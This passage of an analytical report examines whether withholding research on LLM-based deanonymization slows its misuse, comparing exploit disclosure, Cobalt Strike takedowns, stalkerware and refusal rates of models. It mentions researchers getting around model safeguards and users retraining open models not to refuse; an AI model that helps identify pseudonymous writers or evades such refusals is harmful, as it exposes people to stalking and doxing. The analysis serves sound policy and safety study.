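Organizations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when exploit code was published before the patch, and 53 days when the patch came first. Security companies also tended to be slower to release the rules that let their products recognize an attack when the code came first. Cyentia concluded that publishing code before a patch helps attackers more than defenders.

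Both the 98 days and the 10 days depend on the date Cyentia counted from. It timed attacks from the release of the patch. If attackers always begin 30 days after a flaw becomes known, their attacks start 20 days after a patch released on day 10, but 60 days before a patch released on day 90. They look 80 days faster in the second case even though they behaved the same way. Slow vendors also give other people more time to publish code, so their flaws are more likely to end up in the code-first group. Cyentia counted repair times from the flaw's publication, so those times include any wait for the vendor to release a patch. Slow vendors therefore account for some part of both gaps, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much.

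#### Fifteen times the attacks

Cyentia found that about a third of the flaws attackers used had public exploit code. Those flaws drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the other two-thirds, spread across six times as many organizations.

This doesn't mean that publishing code multiplies attacks by 15. People write exploits for the flaws most worth exploiting, in widely used software that anyone can reach over the internet, and attackers would concentrate on those flaws even if nobody published exploit code. Sometimes researchers write the code because criminals are already using the flaw. Sensors probably also recognize an attack better when public code shows what it looks like, so attacks on flaws without public code are probably undercounted.

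Some flaws are so simple that attackers need no code, which might distort the comparison, so Cyentia repeated it with only the flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote machine. The gap grew to nearly 30-fold. That answers the objection about simple flaws, but the comparison still treats a flaw in a program on a million servers the same as one in a program on 50. The internet telescope data couldn't separate cause from popularity either.

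Kenna also had a commercial interest in finding a strong link between exploit code and attacks, because its product treated the existence of exploit code as one sign that a flaw was urgent. That is a reason for caution about the 15-fold figure, but hardly a reason to dismiss the measurements.

In both studies, earlier publication led to earlier attacks. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that defenders moved faster, whereas Cyentia found that they moved slightly slower. Mitra and Ransbotham studied the disclosure of flaws, while Cyentia studied the release of code that exploits them, which is a larger step. Cyentia's comparison is closer to the choice facing a researcher who plans to publish a finding but withhold the code, and it gives moderate support to withholding it.

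### When no patch is coming

In Mitra and Ransbotham's data, the total number of attacks stayed level because something eventually stopped the attacks. Old forum posts can't be patched, so releasing a deanonymization tool a year early gives people with a grudge an extra year to use it, and their use doesn't end any sooner to make up for it. The study's finding that attacks start earlier therefore applies to these tools and favors withholding them, but its finding that the total stays level does not apply.

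How many investigations a delay prevents depends on why use of the tool would have grown. Suppose, with invented figures, that a released pipeline would lead to 100 investigations in its first six months, 200 in the next six and 400 in the six after that. If use grows because people hear about the tool from one another, withholding it for six months delays all of that growth by six months. The figures become 0, 100 and 200, so the delay prevents 400 of the 700 investigations. If use grows because models keep getting better and cheaper, it reaches the level it would have had anyway as soon as the withholding ends. The figures become 0, 200 and 400, so the delay prevents only 100.

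LLM-based OSINT looks more like the second case, because AI companies improve their models on a schedule that doesn't depend on academic papers. Word of mouth must matter too, particularly among people who have never thought of asking an assistant about a stranger.

The delay also helps only if people use it. A software vendor uses it to write a patch. With tools for investigating people, platforms could make bulk downloading harder, AI companies could train their models to refuse more often, and users could post less about themselves. There is little sign so far that anyone has used the time well. Anthropic responded to Li by clarifying the description of its interview dataset. Wen and Li notified the company about their own matches later in the year. Iyyer and his coauthors told Anthropic and OpenAI about their results before publishing them on December 1, 2026, which is too recent to judge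 how the companies have used the time.

Their experiments do suggest that a company could do more, since the same model can evidently be much more reluctant in one place than in another. When they asked Claude Fable 5.2 who had written each of 1,258 Reddit comments, it gave no answer for 323 of them through Claude Code, but for only 14 through the interface that developers use to build their own software.

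Users can do less than companies to protect themselves. Deleting old posts may defeat an agent that has to search for them, but it doesn't remove them from a model that has already trained on them. For anyone who has written a lot online, a delay would have helped only if it had come before that training. Mitra and Ransbotham warn more generally that disclosure may do more harm to weaker, poorer and less sophisticated people. Pseudonymous users who don't follow privacy research are an example.

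### The interview transcripts after Li

Anthropic published its interview transcripts on December 4, 2025. Li emailed the company the next day with the method, the results and several worked examples. A specialist therefore needed about a day to turn the data into a working attack.

In January 2026 Li published the method in outline only and reported matching six of the 24 transcripts that mentioned published work. In February, Lermen and colleagues reported nine matches and estimated that they had found 50% more than Li. But they tried 33 transcripts, so their success rate was 27% compared with Li's 25%, which is no real difference. Both teams had to judge their matches by hand.

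Li had been especially careful to guard the method for getting around the safeguards, but Lermen and colleagues managed without it about a month later.

Ko and colleagues followed in March. They gave the scientists' transcripts to a Gemini agent with web access and also confirmed six identities. They describe Li's study as concurrent work, though they followed its setup. Since neither team has named anybody, Ko and colleagues can't tell whether both teams found the same six people.

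Three teams had the attack working within about three and a half months of the transcripts' release, and none had another's code. The later two had Li's outline and knew that the approach worked, which must have saved them some effort. All three teams were specialists, however, so their success is little evidence of what amateurs could do.

No confirmed public copy of Li's agent or of Lermen and colleagues' pipeline seems to have appeared by early December 2026, almost ten months after the second paper. That is mild evidence that withholding has slowed adoption. If Lermen and colleagues had put the pipeline on GitHub, people would have copied it within a day. But perhaps few people wanted a copy, or those who built one kept it to themselves.

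In *I'm offering a bounty of $500*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong, the writer offered that sum to anyone who could build a similar pipeline, and $1,000 in total if it found the writer's own anonymous Reddit accounts. The writer wanted to know whether to start writing differently on new forums. A commenter objected that the builder might encourage others by putting the tool on GitHub as a portfolio piece or mentioning how little it had cost. The discussion doesn't indicate that anyone claimed the bounty.

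The offer shows that withholding can also stop people from checking their own exposure. Someone planning to expose others wouldn't have asked on LessWrong, but this person asked there, was willing to pay, and still couldn't run the test.

Other researchers have meanwhile published different methods for large collections. *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an LLM system that looks for texts by the same author. It narrows the pool with a quick similarity search, then combines the results of several separate runs. On anonymized reviews, it recovered texts by the same author from pools of tens of thousands with accuracy well above chance, though a random guess would almost never be right. Still, the paper gives anyone trying to rebuild a matching pipeline another description to work from.

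### Older cases of withholding

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It released a small version that month and larger ones in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-size copy, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

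There is little evidence that the nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model prevented much misuse, since no obvious wave of misuse followed the release. The case is more useful for showing how the resources needed to copy a tool affect how quickly others can copy it. Copying GPT-2 took six months because it required money, hardware and training data, none of which are needed to copy a prompt.

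In April 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and two colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that a GPT-4 agent could exploit 87% of a set of 15 known software flaws when given their public descriptions. They withheld their prompts at OpenAI's request. Every other model they tried in the same agent exploited none of the 15, so the result depended on GPT-4, which anybody could pay to use. The agent was only 91 lines of code, so a competent programmer could have rebuilt it quickly. By 2026 criminals were using LLMs to turn patches into exploits within days, but their models were so much stronger than GPT-4 that the missing prompts can't have mattered by then. Withholding the prompts may have slowed adoption for a few months in 2024, but nobody measured that.

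GeoSpy, a tool that estimates a photograph's location from what is visible in it, is the closest parallel to LLM-based OSINT. Anyone could try it until January 2025, when its maker, Graylark Technologies, restricted it to police and other approved customers after the news site 404 Media asked about its potential for stalking. In April, OpenAI released two new reasoning models, and ChatGPT users soon began using them, for fun, to guess where photographs were taken.

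For about three months, closing GeoSpy denied casual users an easy way to work out where a photo was taken. OpenAI's models then provided one, not because OpenAI had set out to replace GeoSpy, but as one of many abilities that came with getting better at reasoning about images.

### How long withholding lasts

In each of these cases, the withholding stopped mattering when something else supplied what the researchers or the company had kept back. That can happen in three ways. Somebody can rebuild it independently, a copy can leak, or a new model can make it unnecessary. If R, L and M are the times until each of these happens, then

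length of the delay = min(R, L, M)

When the timing of three events is uncertain, the first usually happens much sooner than the average wait for any one of them. Suppose each event has a constant chance of happening every month, takes a year on average, and is independent of the others. The first then happens after four months on average. In reality the events are linked, because a better model also helps people rebuild things. They therefore tend to happen close together, and the average wait for the first would be somewhat longer than four months.

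A leak is the least likely of the three here, because only a few academics have the pipeline. If they shared it with a dozen platforms for testing, L would shorten, though probably not by much.

The other two times depend on who wants the tool.

| Who | What they would want from the researchers | What ends the delay first |
|---|---|---|
| State agencies and their contractors | The matching pipeline | Their own programmers rebuild it |
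| Sellers of doxing services | The agent that investigates one person | They rebuild it, and their customers then need only money |
| People who want to screen a whole forum but can't program | The matching pipeline | A coding agent builds it from the paper, or somebody sells one |
| People with one target | A prompt at most | A better model |

Withholding the pipeline delays agencies and contractors by a few weeks of work, and some had built their own profiling tools before any of these papers appeared. It mainly delays the people in the third row, such as an employer who wants to know which staff members post on a complaints forum, or an online mob with a list of hostile accounts. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

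#### Models that need no special prompt

For people investigating a single target, the better model is in some cases already available. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft, without web search. The model named her as the most likely author. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. A week before, the previous version had attributed the film review to someone else. The improvement came from Anthropic's model update, not from a newly published technique.

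Piper's friends who publish little under their own names were safer. The model couldn't name them, although it sometimes guessed a mutual friend.

Iyyer and his coauthors have since tested this on a much larger scale. One of them had helped run ICML 2020, a major machine-learning conference, and still had access to 15,136 of its confidential peer reviews, whose authorship had never been public. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer of 55% of them, with no web access and no list of candidates. When the researchers gave it the conference's public list of reviewers, it correctly named the reviewer of 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews.

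Fable 5.2 also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier, did so for 17%. A username isn't a real name, so a stalker would still have to work out who owned the account. Accuracy depended heavily on how much the person had recently written in the same forum. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of the comments by people with more than 500 posts there over the past year, and 2% of those by people with no recent activity there.

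The better model hasn't yet replaced search tools for the two remaining kinds of target. People who write little but are well documented online are hard to recognize by their writing style and fairly easy to find by searching, which consumer assistants also do. People with few posts and almost no public record are hard to find either way, and publishing a prompt wouldn't expose them.

Iyyer and his coauthors made their prompt public. They argue that delaying the work "would not make these writers any safer" and would only have kept the writers from learning about the risk. This is convincing for the prompt, since a person who types the obvious question gets most of the benefit. The argument doesn't extend to a tool that takes engineering to build, and they don't claim it does.

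### Whether write-ups teach the models

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick each identified more than 40% of the people in Wen and Li's 143 test interviews. Both models came out in April 2025, eight months before Li's attack, so neither can have learned how to do this from the papers of 2026. They could already read a description, think of search terms and compare the results, because AI companies train these skills into every assistant. Patrick Fussell of IBM worries that models learn attack techniques from published write-ups, but for deanonymization these results are evidence against that.

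Keeping papers about deanonymization out of the training data wouldn't stop a model from naming authors from memory, because the model relies on having seen the author's own writing in training. Iyyer and his coauthors asked models to rate how familiar they were with a person, given only the name or username. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated most familiar, and in none of those by people it rated unfamiliar.

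Piper often asks models to guess who wrote a text and then writes about it. A reader of her article suggested that a model trained on her writing may therefore have learned that she is a good guess whenever it is asked to name an author. That might explain some of her results, but it can't explain the ICML reviews, because the thousands of reviewers haven't been writing articles about such tests.

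An assistant with web search can read a paper when a user asks about it, even if the paper wasn't in its training data, so withholding a write-up would mean keeping it off the public web. Fussell's concern is stronger for details a model couldn't easily derive, such as an unusual flaw in a particular program. In deanonymization research, the closest equivalent is a method for getting around a model's safeguards. Li withheld such a method, and because companies can fix these weaknesses, the delay gives them time to do so.

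### What is still worth withholding

Keeping a prompt secret achieves very little, since an ordinary request to a consumer assistant works about as well. Wording does make some difference. In a related test of whether models could tell if a human or an AI had come up with a text's ideas, Iyyer and his coauthors found that one feature of their prompt improved a model's accuracy on some texts by more than ten percentage points. A secret prompt may be somewhat better than an amateur's first attempt, but the amateur can try again, and next year's model will probably depend less on the prompt's wording.

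Code is worth withholding when it is hard to write, which is true of the matching pipeline but not of an agent that looks up one person. Lermen and colleagues have described all four of the pipeline's stages, so a good coding agent could use their description to start rebuilding it. But someone still has to run the coding agent, collect the profiles and notice when the output is nonsense. Withholding the pipeline probably still slows people who couldn't do those things, but it also makes it harder for researchers to check the results and for people to test themselves.

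The case for secrecy is strongest for data about real people. A file that links accounts to names can do harm without any tool or skill, and better models don't make it less dangerous. The researchers have mostly handled such data carefully. Wen and Li print the prompt that generated their invented interviews but withhold the interviews and answers, because the interviews are based on real people. They plan to let others test models through a hosted service with controlled access. Ko and colleagues published the code for their benchmark, which uses made-up records, and withheld the evidence that identified real people. In the ICML study, only the coauthor who had helped run the conference and the AI companies whose models processed the text saw the reviews.

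The owner of a dataset has very little time to withdraw it before copies are made. Li's paper cites an archived copy of the interview dataset dated December 7, 2025, three days after the release. If Anthropic had taken the transcripts down that week, as Li suggested, it would have stopped some casual readers, but a determined researcher could still have read them in the archive.

Restricting access to a model can work, but how well depends on the task. The best open models in Wen and Li's tests already matched the commercial ones at searching the web and checking candidates, and no company can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. The one open model that Iyyer and his coauthors tested on recognizing ICML reviewers from memory, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named 5% of them, a tenth of Fable 5.2's rate. Fable 5.2 already refuses such questions a quarter of the time in Claude Code. If Anthropic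 made it refuse them everywhere, that would protect people who write a great deal until open models or a less cautious competitor caught up, but it would do much less for people whom any assistant can find with a search engine.

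## What else slows a tool's spread

Researchers can hold a tool back only until it gets out. After that, slowing its spread is up to others, such as the company that owns it, the firms that host or sell it, and the courts. They have been trying for years to slow the spread of Cobalt Strike and stalkerware.

### The campaign against pirated Cobalt Strike

An intruder using Cobalt Strike needs a server on the internet to control the infected machines, and some company has to host that server. On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra (which owns Cobalt Strike) and Health-ISAC (a group through which healthcare organizations warn one another about threats) to act against the servers criminals were using. The order let them alert internet providers and national response teams, who could take the servers offline. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security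 tools* (2023) links the ransomware associated with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries.

In the last week of June 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners acted against 690 malicious copies of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, Fortra and its partners had seized over 200 domains by March 2025. Once found, servers stayed up for an average of less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. Fortra said the number of unauthorized copies in use had fallen 80% in two years.

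The share of Mandiant's cases that involved Beacon, Cobalt Strike's implant, also fell sharply, from 28% in 2021 to 15% in 2022, 10% in 2023, 5% in 2024 and 2% in 2025, according to Kutscher. But the fall started before the court order. If the share had kept shrinking by the same proportion each year as in 2022, it would have been about 2.3% in 2025, close to the actual 2%. One year's drop is a poor basis for a projection, though, and British police had been working with companies on the problem since about the start of 2022. The proportional decline was also slowest in 2023 and fastest in 2025, so the takedowns may have kept the share from leveling off. It is unclear how much of the fall they caused.

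The decline looks much smaller in Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). More than half of the servers the company found controlling attack tools in 2025 ran Cobalt Strike, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Part of that drop occurred because the company tracked more tools, and detections of Cobalt Strike fell only slightly. Cobalt Strike was still among the top ten malware families in the first half of 2026, according to Recorded Future (2026).

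Mandiant counts break-ins at organizations that hire it, while Recorded Future counts servers, some of which belong to licensed testers. Criminals may also have moved to hosting providers that ignore complaints, or kept using Cobalt Strike against victims who can't afford Mandiant. Fortra's 80% figure covers an earlier period, so it doesn't directly contradict Recorded Future, but outsiders can't check it and Fortra has a commercial reason to report success.

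Intruders also had many other tools to switch to. Among the servers Recorded Future tracked, Supershell's share rose from under 0.5% in 2024 to over 2% in 2025, and RedGuard's rose from about 2% to 5%. Mandiant found AdaptixC2's backdoor in 5% of its 2025 ransomware cases. Across those ransomware cases, attackers used legitimate programs, such as file archivers and Windows' own administration tools, much more often than malware. Ransomware gangs listed more victims on their leak sites in 2025 than in 2024, so losing Cobalt Strike doesn't seem to have slowed them much.

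The crackdown may have affected less skilled criminals more. Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency said that illegal copies let people launch attacks with "little or no technical expertise". The agency attributes this partly to the free guides and videos that come with the legal version. Someone who depended on the guides and videos would have more trouble switching to an obscure tool, but nobody has counted how many people gave up.

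### Free tools that their owners try to recall

Fortra could go to court to remove pirated copies of Cobalt Strike because it sold the tool, but the developer of a free tool can usually do little more than delete the original.

On October 8, 2026, the developer of ARTEX, a framework in which LLMs run attacks on networks, removed it from GitHub. Security companies had already tied it to intrusions by state-aligned groups. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that Intezer found 8,427 web consoles for operating ARTEX exposed on the internet between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Fewer than ten new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal. An English translation of ARTEX appeared on the day the original came down, and by late November GitHub users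 had copied it more than 6,900 times.

Many of the consoles belong to researchers and authorized testers, and any console that moved to a new address counts twice. The removal clearly came too late to keep users away, but it probably didn't cause the surge, since news of the attacks and an English version would have attracted them anyway.

The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, another AI attack tool, in late September 2026 and withdrew the free version about two months later because attackers were using it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that users had made over 1,300 copies by then. Some independent copies are still online.

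If Lermen and colleagues released their matching pipeline, it would be just as hard to take back. It would also be harder to trace, because people could match accounts on a laptop without a console that researchers can find and count.

### Action against stalkerware sellers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought its first stalkerware case in 2019, against a company called Retina-X. The settlement barred Retina-X from selling monitoring apps unless it ensured that buyers had a legitimate purpose. In 2021 the FTC banned the company behind the app SpyFone, and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. In 2022 TechCrunch linked another phone-monitoring operation, SpyTrac, to developers with ties to the banned company. In 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to lift the ban, and it refused.

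A ban like this can last for years, but it binds only the people and companies it names. It is also much easier to enforce against an American company than against a seller abroad.

App stores can act against many products at once. Researchers from the security company NortonLifeLock, Cornell Tech and New York University used data on the apps installed on people's phones to score each app by how likely it was to appear alongside known stalkerware. Coalition Against Stalkerware's *Researchers find more than 1,000 “creepware” apps on Google Play* reports that they identified 1,095 apps. Google judged that about three-quarters of them broke its rules and removed more than 800. Some apps on the researchers' list were not stalkerware but flooded a person with text messages or faked the sender's name, which an abuser might also want to do.

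A seller can stay in business after losing its place in the store. Of the four stalkerware families that Vijay and colleagues studied, two lost their listings, one in 2019 and the other in late 2021, and both came back. The first returned in 2023 with a milder app, while its seller went on offering the more invasive versions elsewhere. The second returned as a companion to an app outside the store. A third family, which had never been in the store, had a history of security failures. Its makers renamed it in 2024, but the app looked and worked the same. The fourth stayed in the store throughout, though its seller took nearly three years to add a label that Google requires of monitoring apps.

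So three of the four families came back or carried on in another form. The rate across the industry is probably lower, though nobody seems to have measured it, because Vijay and colleagues chose these families partly because each one illustrated a different way of adapting.

Breaches have shut down some sellers faster than regulators have. Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie stopped working, and their websites disappeared, about three months after their breach in February 2025. Malwarebytes' *Stalkerware apps go dark after data breach* (2025) found that six more brands linked to the same company had gone offline. TechCrunch suggested that the operators wanted to avoid legal trouble. Having already run nine brands, the company could probably launch another easily, but it would have to find its customers again.

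Antivirus software works on the victim's phone, so it can catch an app whatever its seller calls it, but it catches blatant ones best. When Vijay and colleagues submitted their samples to VirusTotal, an average of 32 of its 66 scanners flagged each version of the app family whose seller had openly advertised it for spying on partners. Only two flagged the typical version of a child-safety app, and none flagged the new store version of the anti-theft app. It is partly reasonable to flag the store versions less often because they do less, but an abuser who mainly wants to know where someone is doesn't need the missing features.

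### What model companies can refuse or notice

Lermen and colleagues' pipeline splits deanonymization into "seemingly benign summarization, search and ranking tasks", so they doubt that LLM providers can block it. A provider would see requests to summarize a profile or to pick the best match from several, and recruiters and market researchers routinely send similar requests.

This argument works best against a model that judges each request separately. It is weaker against a provider that looks at everything an account does, because summarizing 89,000 strangers' profiles is unusual even if each summary looks harmless. It is also weaker in the most ordinary case, where someone pastes in a stranger's posts and asks who wrote them.

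The evidence since February 2026 is mixed. Anthropic caught S2T's profiling platform at the pilot stage, even though sorting batches of public posts, as the platform did, looks fairly innocent. But one of the Chinese offices Anthropic caught was already producing thousands of investigations a month. No provider has published an estimate of how many such users it misses.

Refusals can work well against people who accept the first answer, and experiments by Wen and Li and by Iyyer and his coauthors suggest that companies could make their models refuse more often. But stricter refusals would also frustrate reporters, historians and people checking how exposed their own accounts are.

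Open models limit how long any of this lasts, because they are some months behind the best closed models. Their makers can't monitor how they are used, and users can retrain them not to refuse. Suppose the gap is six months (an invented figure). If a company's newest model refuses to identify people, someone who can run an open model can get the same level of ability within about six months.

The delay is even shorter if an older model is good enough for the job, as open models already are for finding people through web search. Against a competent user, refusals by closed models now mainly protect people whom only those models can recognize from their writing.

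Someone competent also has to set up the open model and connect it to a search engine. Most people with a grudge won't do that, but somebody running a doxing service might do it for them. Provider controls can therefore keep working against unskilled users after organized users have got past them, until someone packages an open model as a cheap service.

### Limits on data

In 2023 Reddit began charging for heavy use of its data interface and cut off Pushshift, an archive that researchers had relied on to search old posts. This made collecting a whole forum more expensive or more difficult for everyone, including academics. Copies of older posts were already circulating, so the change mainly protects what people have written since.

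American courts have given platforms limited help against scraping. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the analytics company hiQ, an appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public pages probably didn't violate the federal hacking law, though LinkedIn later won its claim that hiQ had breached its user agreement. In 2024 a judge found that Meta's terms didn't forbid the company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. Platforms therefore have a stronger claim against scrapers who log in, and more reason to put posts behind a login.

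Legal restrictions on one supplier of face search did not stop people from using another. Clearview AI built a search engine from billions of photographs it had scraped from the web. Several European regulators fined it €20 million or more each, and a 2022 settlement barred it from selling its face database to most private companies in the United States, though it kept its police customers. In 2024, the Harvard students who built I-XRAY used a different face search engine that was open to the public.

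Rules on data brokers limit another source. Since January 2026 Californians have been able to use a single request to tell every broker registered in the state to delete their personal data, and brokers had to start acting on these requests in August. This could remove home addresses and phone-location records that an agent would otherwise use. But broker rules wouldn't cover the official register and public directories that the agents in Thees and colleagues' Swiss experiment relied on, or what people have said about themselves on a forum.

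### Privacy and stalking law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts what organizations can do with personal data, including data people have posted publicly. An employer who ran every account on a complaints forum through a matching tool would have to justify doing so. But the regulation exempts purely personal activity, so it generally wouldn't apply to a man who looked up his ex-girlfriend's new account and told no one.

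Stalking laws usually require a pattern of behavior, and a single search isn't one. Some newer laws apply earlier, such as the Dutch law that made doxing a crime in January 2024. It covers collecting someone's personal details in order to intimidate them, as well as publishing them. A prosecutor still has to prove the intent, and somebody has to discover the search first, which may not happen until a stranger turns up at the victim's door.

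### Which controls reach whom

The table gives a rough judgment of whether each control stops people without skills, organized groups, or both, and whether its effect is brief or lasting. Some entries rest on a single case, and how data limits and the law affect LLM-based OSINT is mostly untested.

| Control | Unskilled users | Organized users | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking down pirated Cobalt Strike servers | Probably deters some | Many switch tools | While the takedowns continue |
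| Removing a free tool from GitHub | Little effect | Little effect | Until someone reposts a copy, often the same day |
| Removing stalkerware from app stores | Stops people who look only there | Sellers move elsewhere | Until a seller returns, sometimes years later |
| Banning or closing a seller | Customers must find another | Stops the named seller | Years for a ban; unknown for a closure |
| Antivirus detection | Works if the victim has good software | Works on apps sold by any company | While it keeps up with new versions |
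| Refusals by models | Probably stop many | Little effect | Until someone packages an open model |
| Monitoring by model companies | Seldom notices a single search | Catches some, often late | Until the user changes models |
| Limits on scraping and bulk data | Little effect on one person's posts | Raise the cost of mass matching | Lasting for new posts, weak for old ones |
| Privacy and stalking law | Mostly applies after harm | Binds companies more than criminals or foreign states | Lasting, but slow to enforce |

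Controls last longest when they apply to something the user needs repeatedly, such as a server that must stay online, a subscription, or new posts. Investigating one person requires little of this, because the user may need an assistant for only ten minutes and the posts may be years old.

For that kind of search, refusals by the popular consumer assistants are the only control in the table that reaches unskilled people and works before they have the target's name. A few companies make those assistants, so a handful of decisions could affect most casual users. Refusals can help even if the companies don't all agree to them, but a user refused by one assistant can ask another.

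## A forecast for LLM-based OSINT through 2029

Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast of how quickly LLM-based OSINT will spread. Lermen and colleagues expect future models to put their attack within reach of nearly every adversary, but they give no year. The best starting point is therefore how quickly similar tools have spread.

### Choosing the reference classes

Reference-class forecasting means using the outcomes of similar past cases as a first estimate, then adjusting for how the new case differs. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, calls this the outside view. The usual alternative is the inside view, in which planners reason from the details of their own project. Flyvbjerg and two colleagues developed the method after studying inaccurate demand forecasts for public works.

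In McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls writing a school curriculum with colleagues and expecting to finish in about two years. When he asked one of them, Seymour, how similar teams had done, Seymour estimated that 40% had failed and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman treats a figure like this as an anchor that a forecaster should adjust only for specific information. If all anyone knows about a woman is that she lives in New York City, the best guess at her height is the average for women there. Learning that her son is the starting center on his school basketball team justifies a higher guess.

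LLM-based OSINT resembles software exploits, attack frameworks and stalkerware in different ways, so the choice of class affects the answer.

| Feature of LLM-based OSINT | Exploits | Frameworks | Stalkerware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable reader can rebuild it from a description | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| It keeps working after defenders learn of it | Only on unpatched machines | Yes | Yes |
| It gets better without effort by the user | No | Yes, through new modules | Partly |
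| People without technical skill can use it | Rarely | Some can | Yes |
| The user often has one person in mind | Rarely | Rarely | Yes |
| It works on strangers at a distance | Yes | Yes | No |

Attackers adopt exploits fastest, within days or weeks, but they hurry because patches remove their targets. Frameworks are a better guide to how quickly states and criminals will adopt LLMs for investigating people. Attackers began abusing frameworks between a few months and three years after release, and Cobalt Strike took about three more years to spread from capable groups to a mix of more and less capable attackers. Government offices were already using LLMs to investigate people in 2026, so at the same pace a similar mix of users would have adopted them by 2029.

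Stalkerware is the best precedent for how individuals with a personal target will adopt these tools. But nobody measured its first six years, so it is better evidence of who the users will be than of when they will start.

### How soon open models catch up

Refusals and bans by model companies stop working once an open model is good enough to investigate people, so the forecast depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones.

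Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months on its general ability index between January and May 2026. In *Open-weight models*, it gives a gap of six to seven months for hacking skills and about seven for a test on furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a gap of four to seven months for hacking, from Britain's AI Safety Institute. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more realistic, since developers can tune a model to public tests.

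Four to ten months is a reasonable base rate for how long open models take to catch up. They have already caught up at finding people through web search, but they were far behind Fable 5.2 at recognizing authors from memory in the tests that Iyyer and his coauthors published in December 2026. Adding the base rate to that date suggests that an open model will match Fable 5.2 at recognizing authors between April and October 2027. It could take longer, since the skill depends on how much text a model remembers, and smaller models probably remember less.

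Who controls a model matters a good deal. The standing instruction that Wen and Li tested cut average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but someone running their own copy of a model would leave it out.

### The Bass model

Reference classes suggest when a tool might start to spread, but not the shape of its adoption curve. Marketing researchers often forecast that curve with a model Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of new products.

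As *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* explains, the model starts from people who haven't yet adopted the product. At any moment they adopt it at a rate

f / (1 − F) = p + qF

where F is the share of eventual adopters who already have it and f is how fast that share is growing. If M is the number of possible adopters and N the number so far, then F = N/M, and multiplying through gives

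new adopters per month = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

The coefficient p measures adoption prompted by outside information, such as a news story or an advertisement, and q measures imitation, or adoption prompted by other people's use. While N is small, almost all adoption comes from outside information. As N grows, imitation drives most adoption until few potential adopters remain.

*Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives the time of peak uptake as

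ln(q/p) / (p + q)

and the number of new adopters at the peak as M(p + q)²/4q per month. The peak exists only if q is larger than p. Otherwise uptake is highest on the first day and falls from there.

If p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 a month, the peak comes at about 7.1 months, or 9.0 months if withholding halves p. These values and the alternatives in the table are invented, because nobody has the data to estimate real ones.

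| Case | p | q | Peak uptake | Adopted by month 6 | Adopted by month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers release the code | 0.02 | 0.4 | 7.1 months | 35% | 88% |
| Withholding halves p | 0.01 | 0.4 | 9.0 months | 21% | 77% |
| Withholding halves p and q | 0.01 | 0.2 | 14.3 months | 11% | 35% |

Halving p delays adoption by less than two months, because imitation soon drives most of it. Halving both p and q doubles the time needed to reach any given level of adoption. After two years, over 99% of possible adopters have the tool in the baseline case and with p halved, compared with 88% with both halved. So withholding the tool delays its spread by a couple of months if it only makes people slower to hear about it, and by much longer if it also stops users from passing working copies to one another.

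The spread of AI doxing tools on one far-right imageboard suggests that imitation is the more likely of these for looking up one person. In August 2026, Antipov reported that Open Measures researchers had found discussions there of at least three such tools, the earliest from October 2025. Their makers connected existing LLMs to leaked databases and search services. One maker shared a tool with other members, who tried it on real people and suggested features. The researchers later found mentions of the tools on another forum and in a Discord channel. This imitation began about three months before Li's paper came out, and withholding academic code did nothing to stop it.

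The table's parameters are monthly, but marketers usually fit the model to yearly sales, with typical values for consumer goods close to 0.03 and 0.4 a year. If the same values were yearly, the first case in the table would peak after 7.1 years instead of 7.1 months. The monthly scale assumes that this ability spreads about twelve times as fast as an ordinary household product. That assumption is plausible for something people can do with an assistant they already have.

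Falling prices can also speed up adoption. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note, describes an extended version of the model in which a multiplier raises the rate of uptake when the price drops or advertising grows. A price that falls tenfold in a year drops by about 17% a month. If every 1% off the price makes uptake 1% faster (another invented figure), the peak comes at 6.1 months instead of 7.1, or at 7.7 instead of 9.0 if withholding has halved p.

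Withholding might also reduce M, by keeping out people who would never manage without ready-made code. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure let attacks reach more firms and reach them sooner, but this is weak support because the study counted attacked firms rather than attackers. M doesn't appear in the formula for the peak's timing, so a smaller M would reduce the number of users in every month without changing the date of the peak.

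### The forecast

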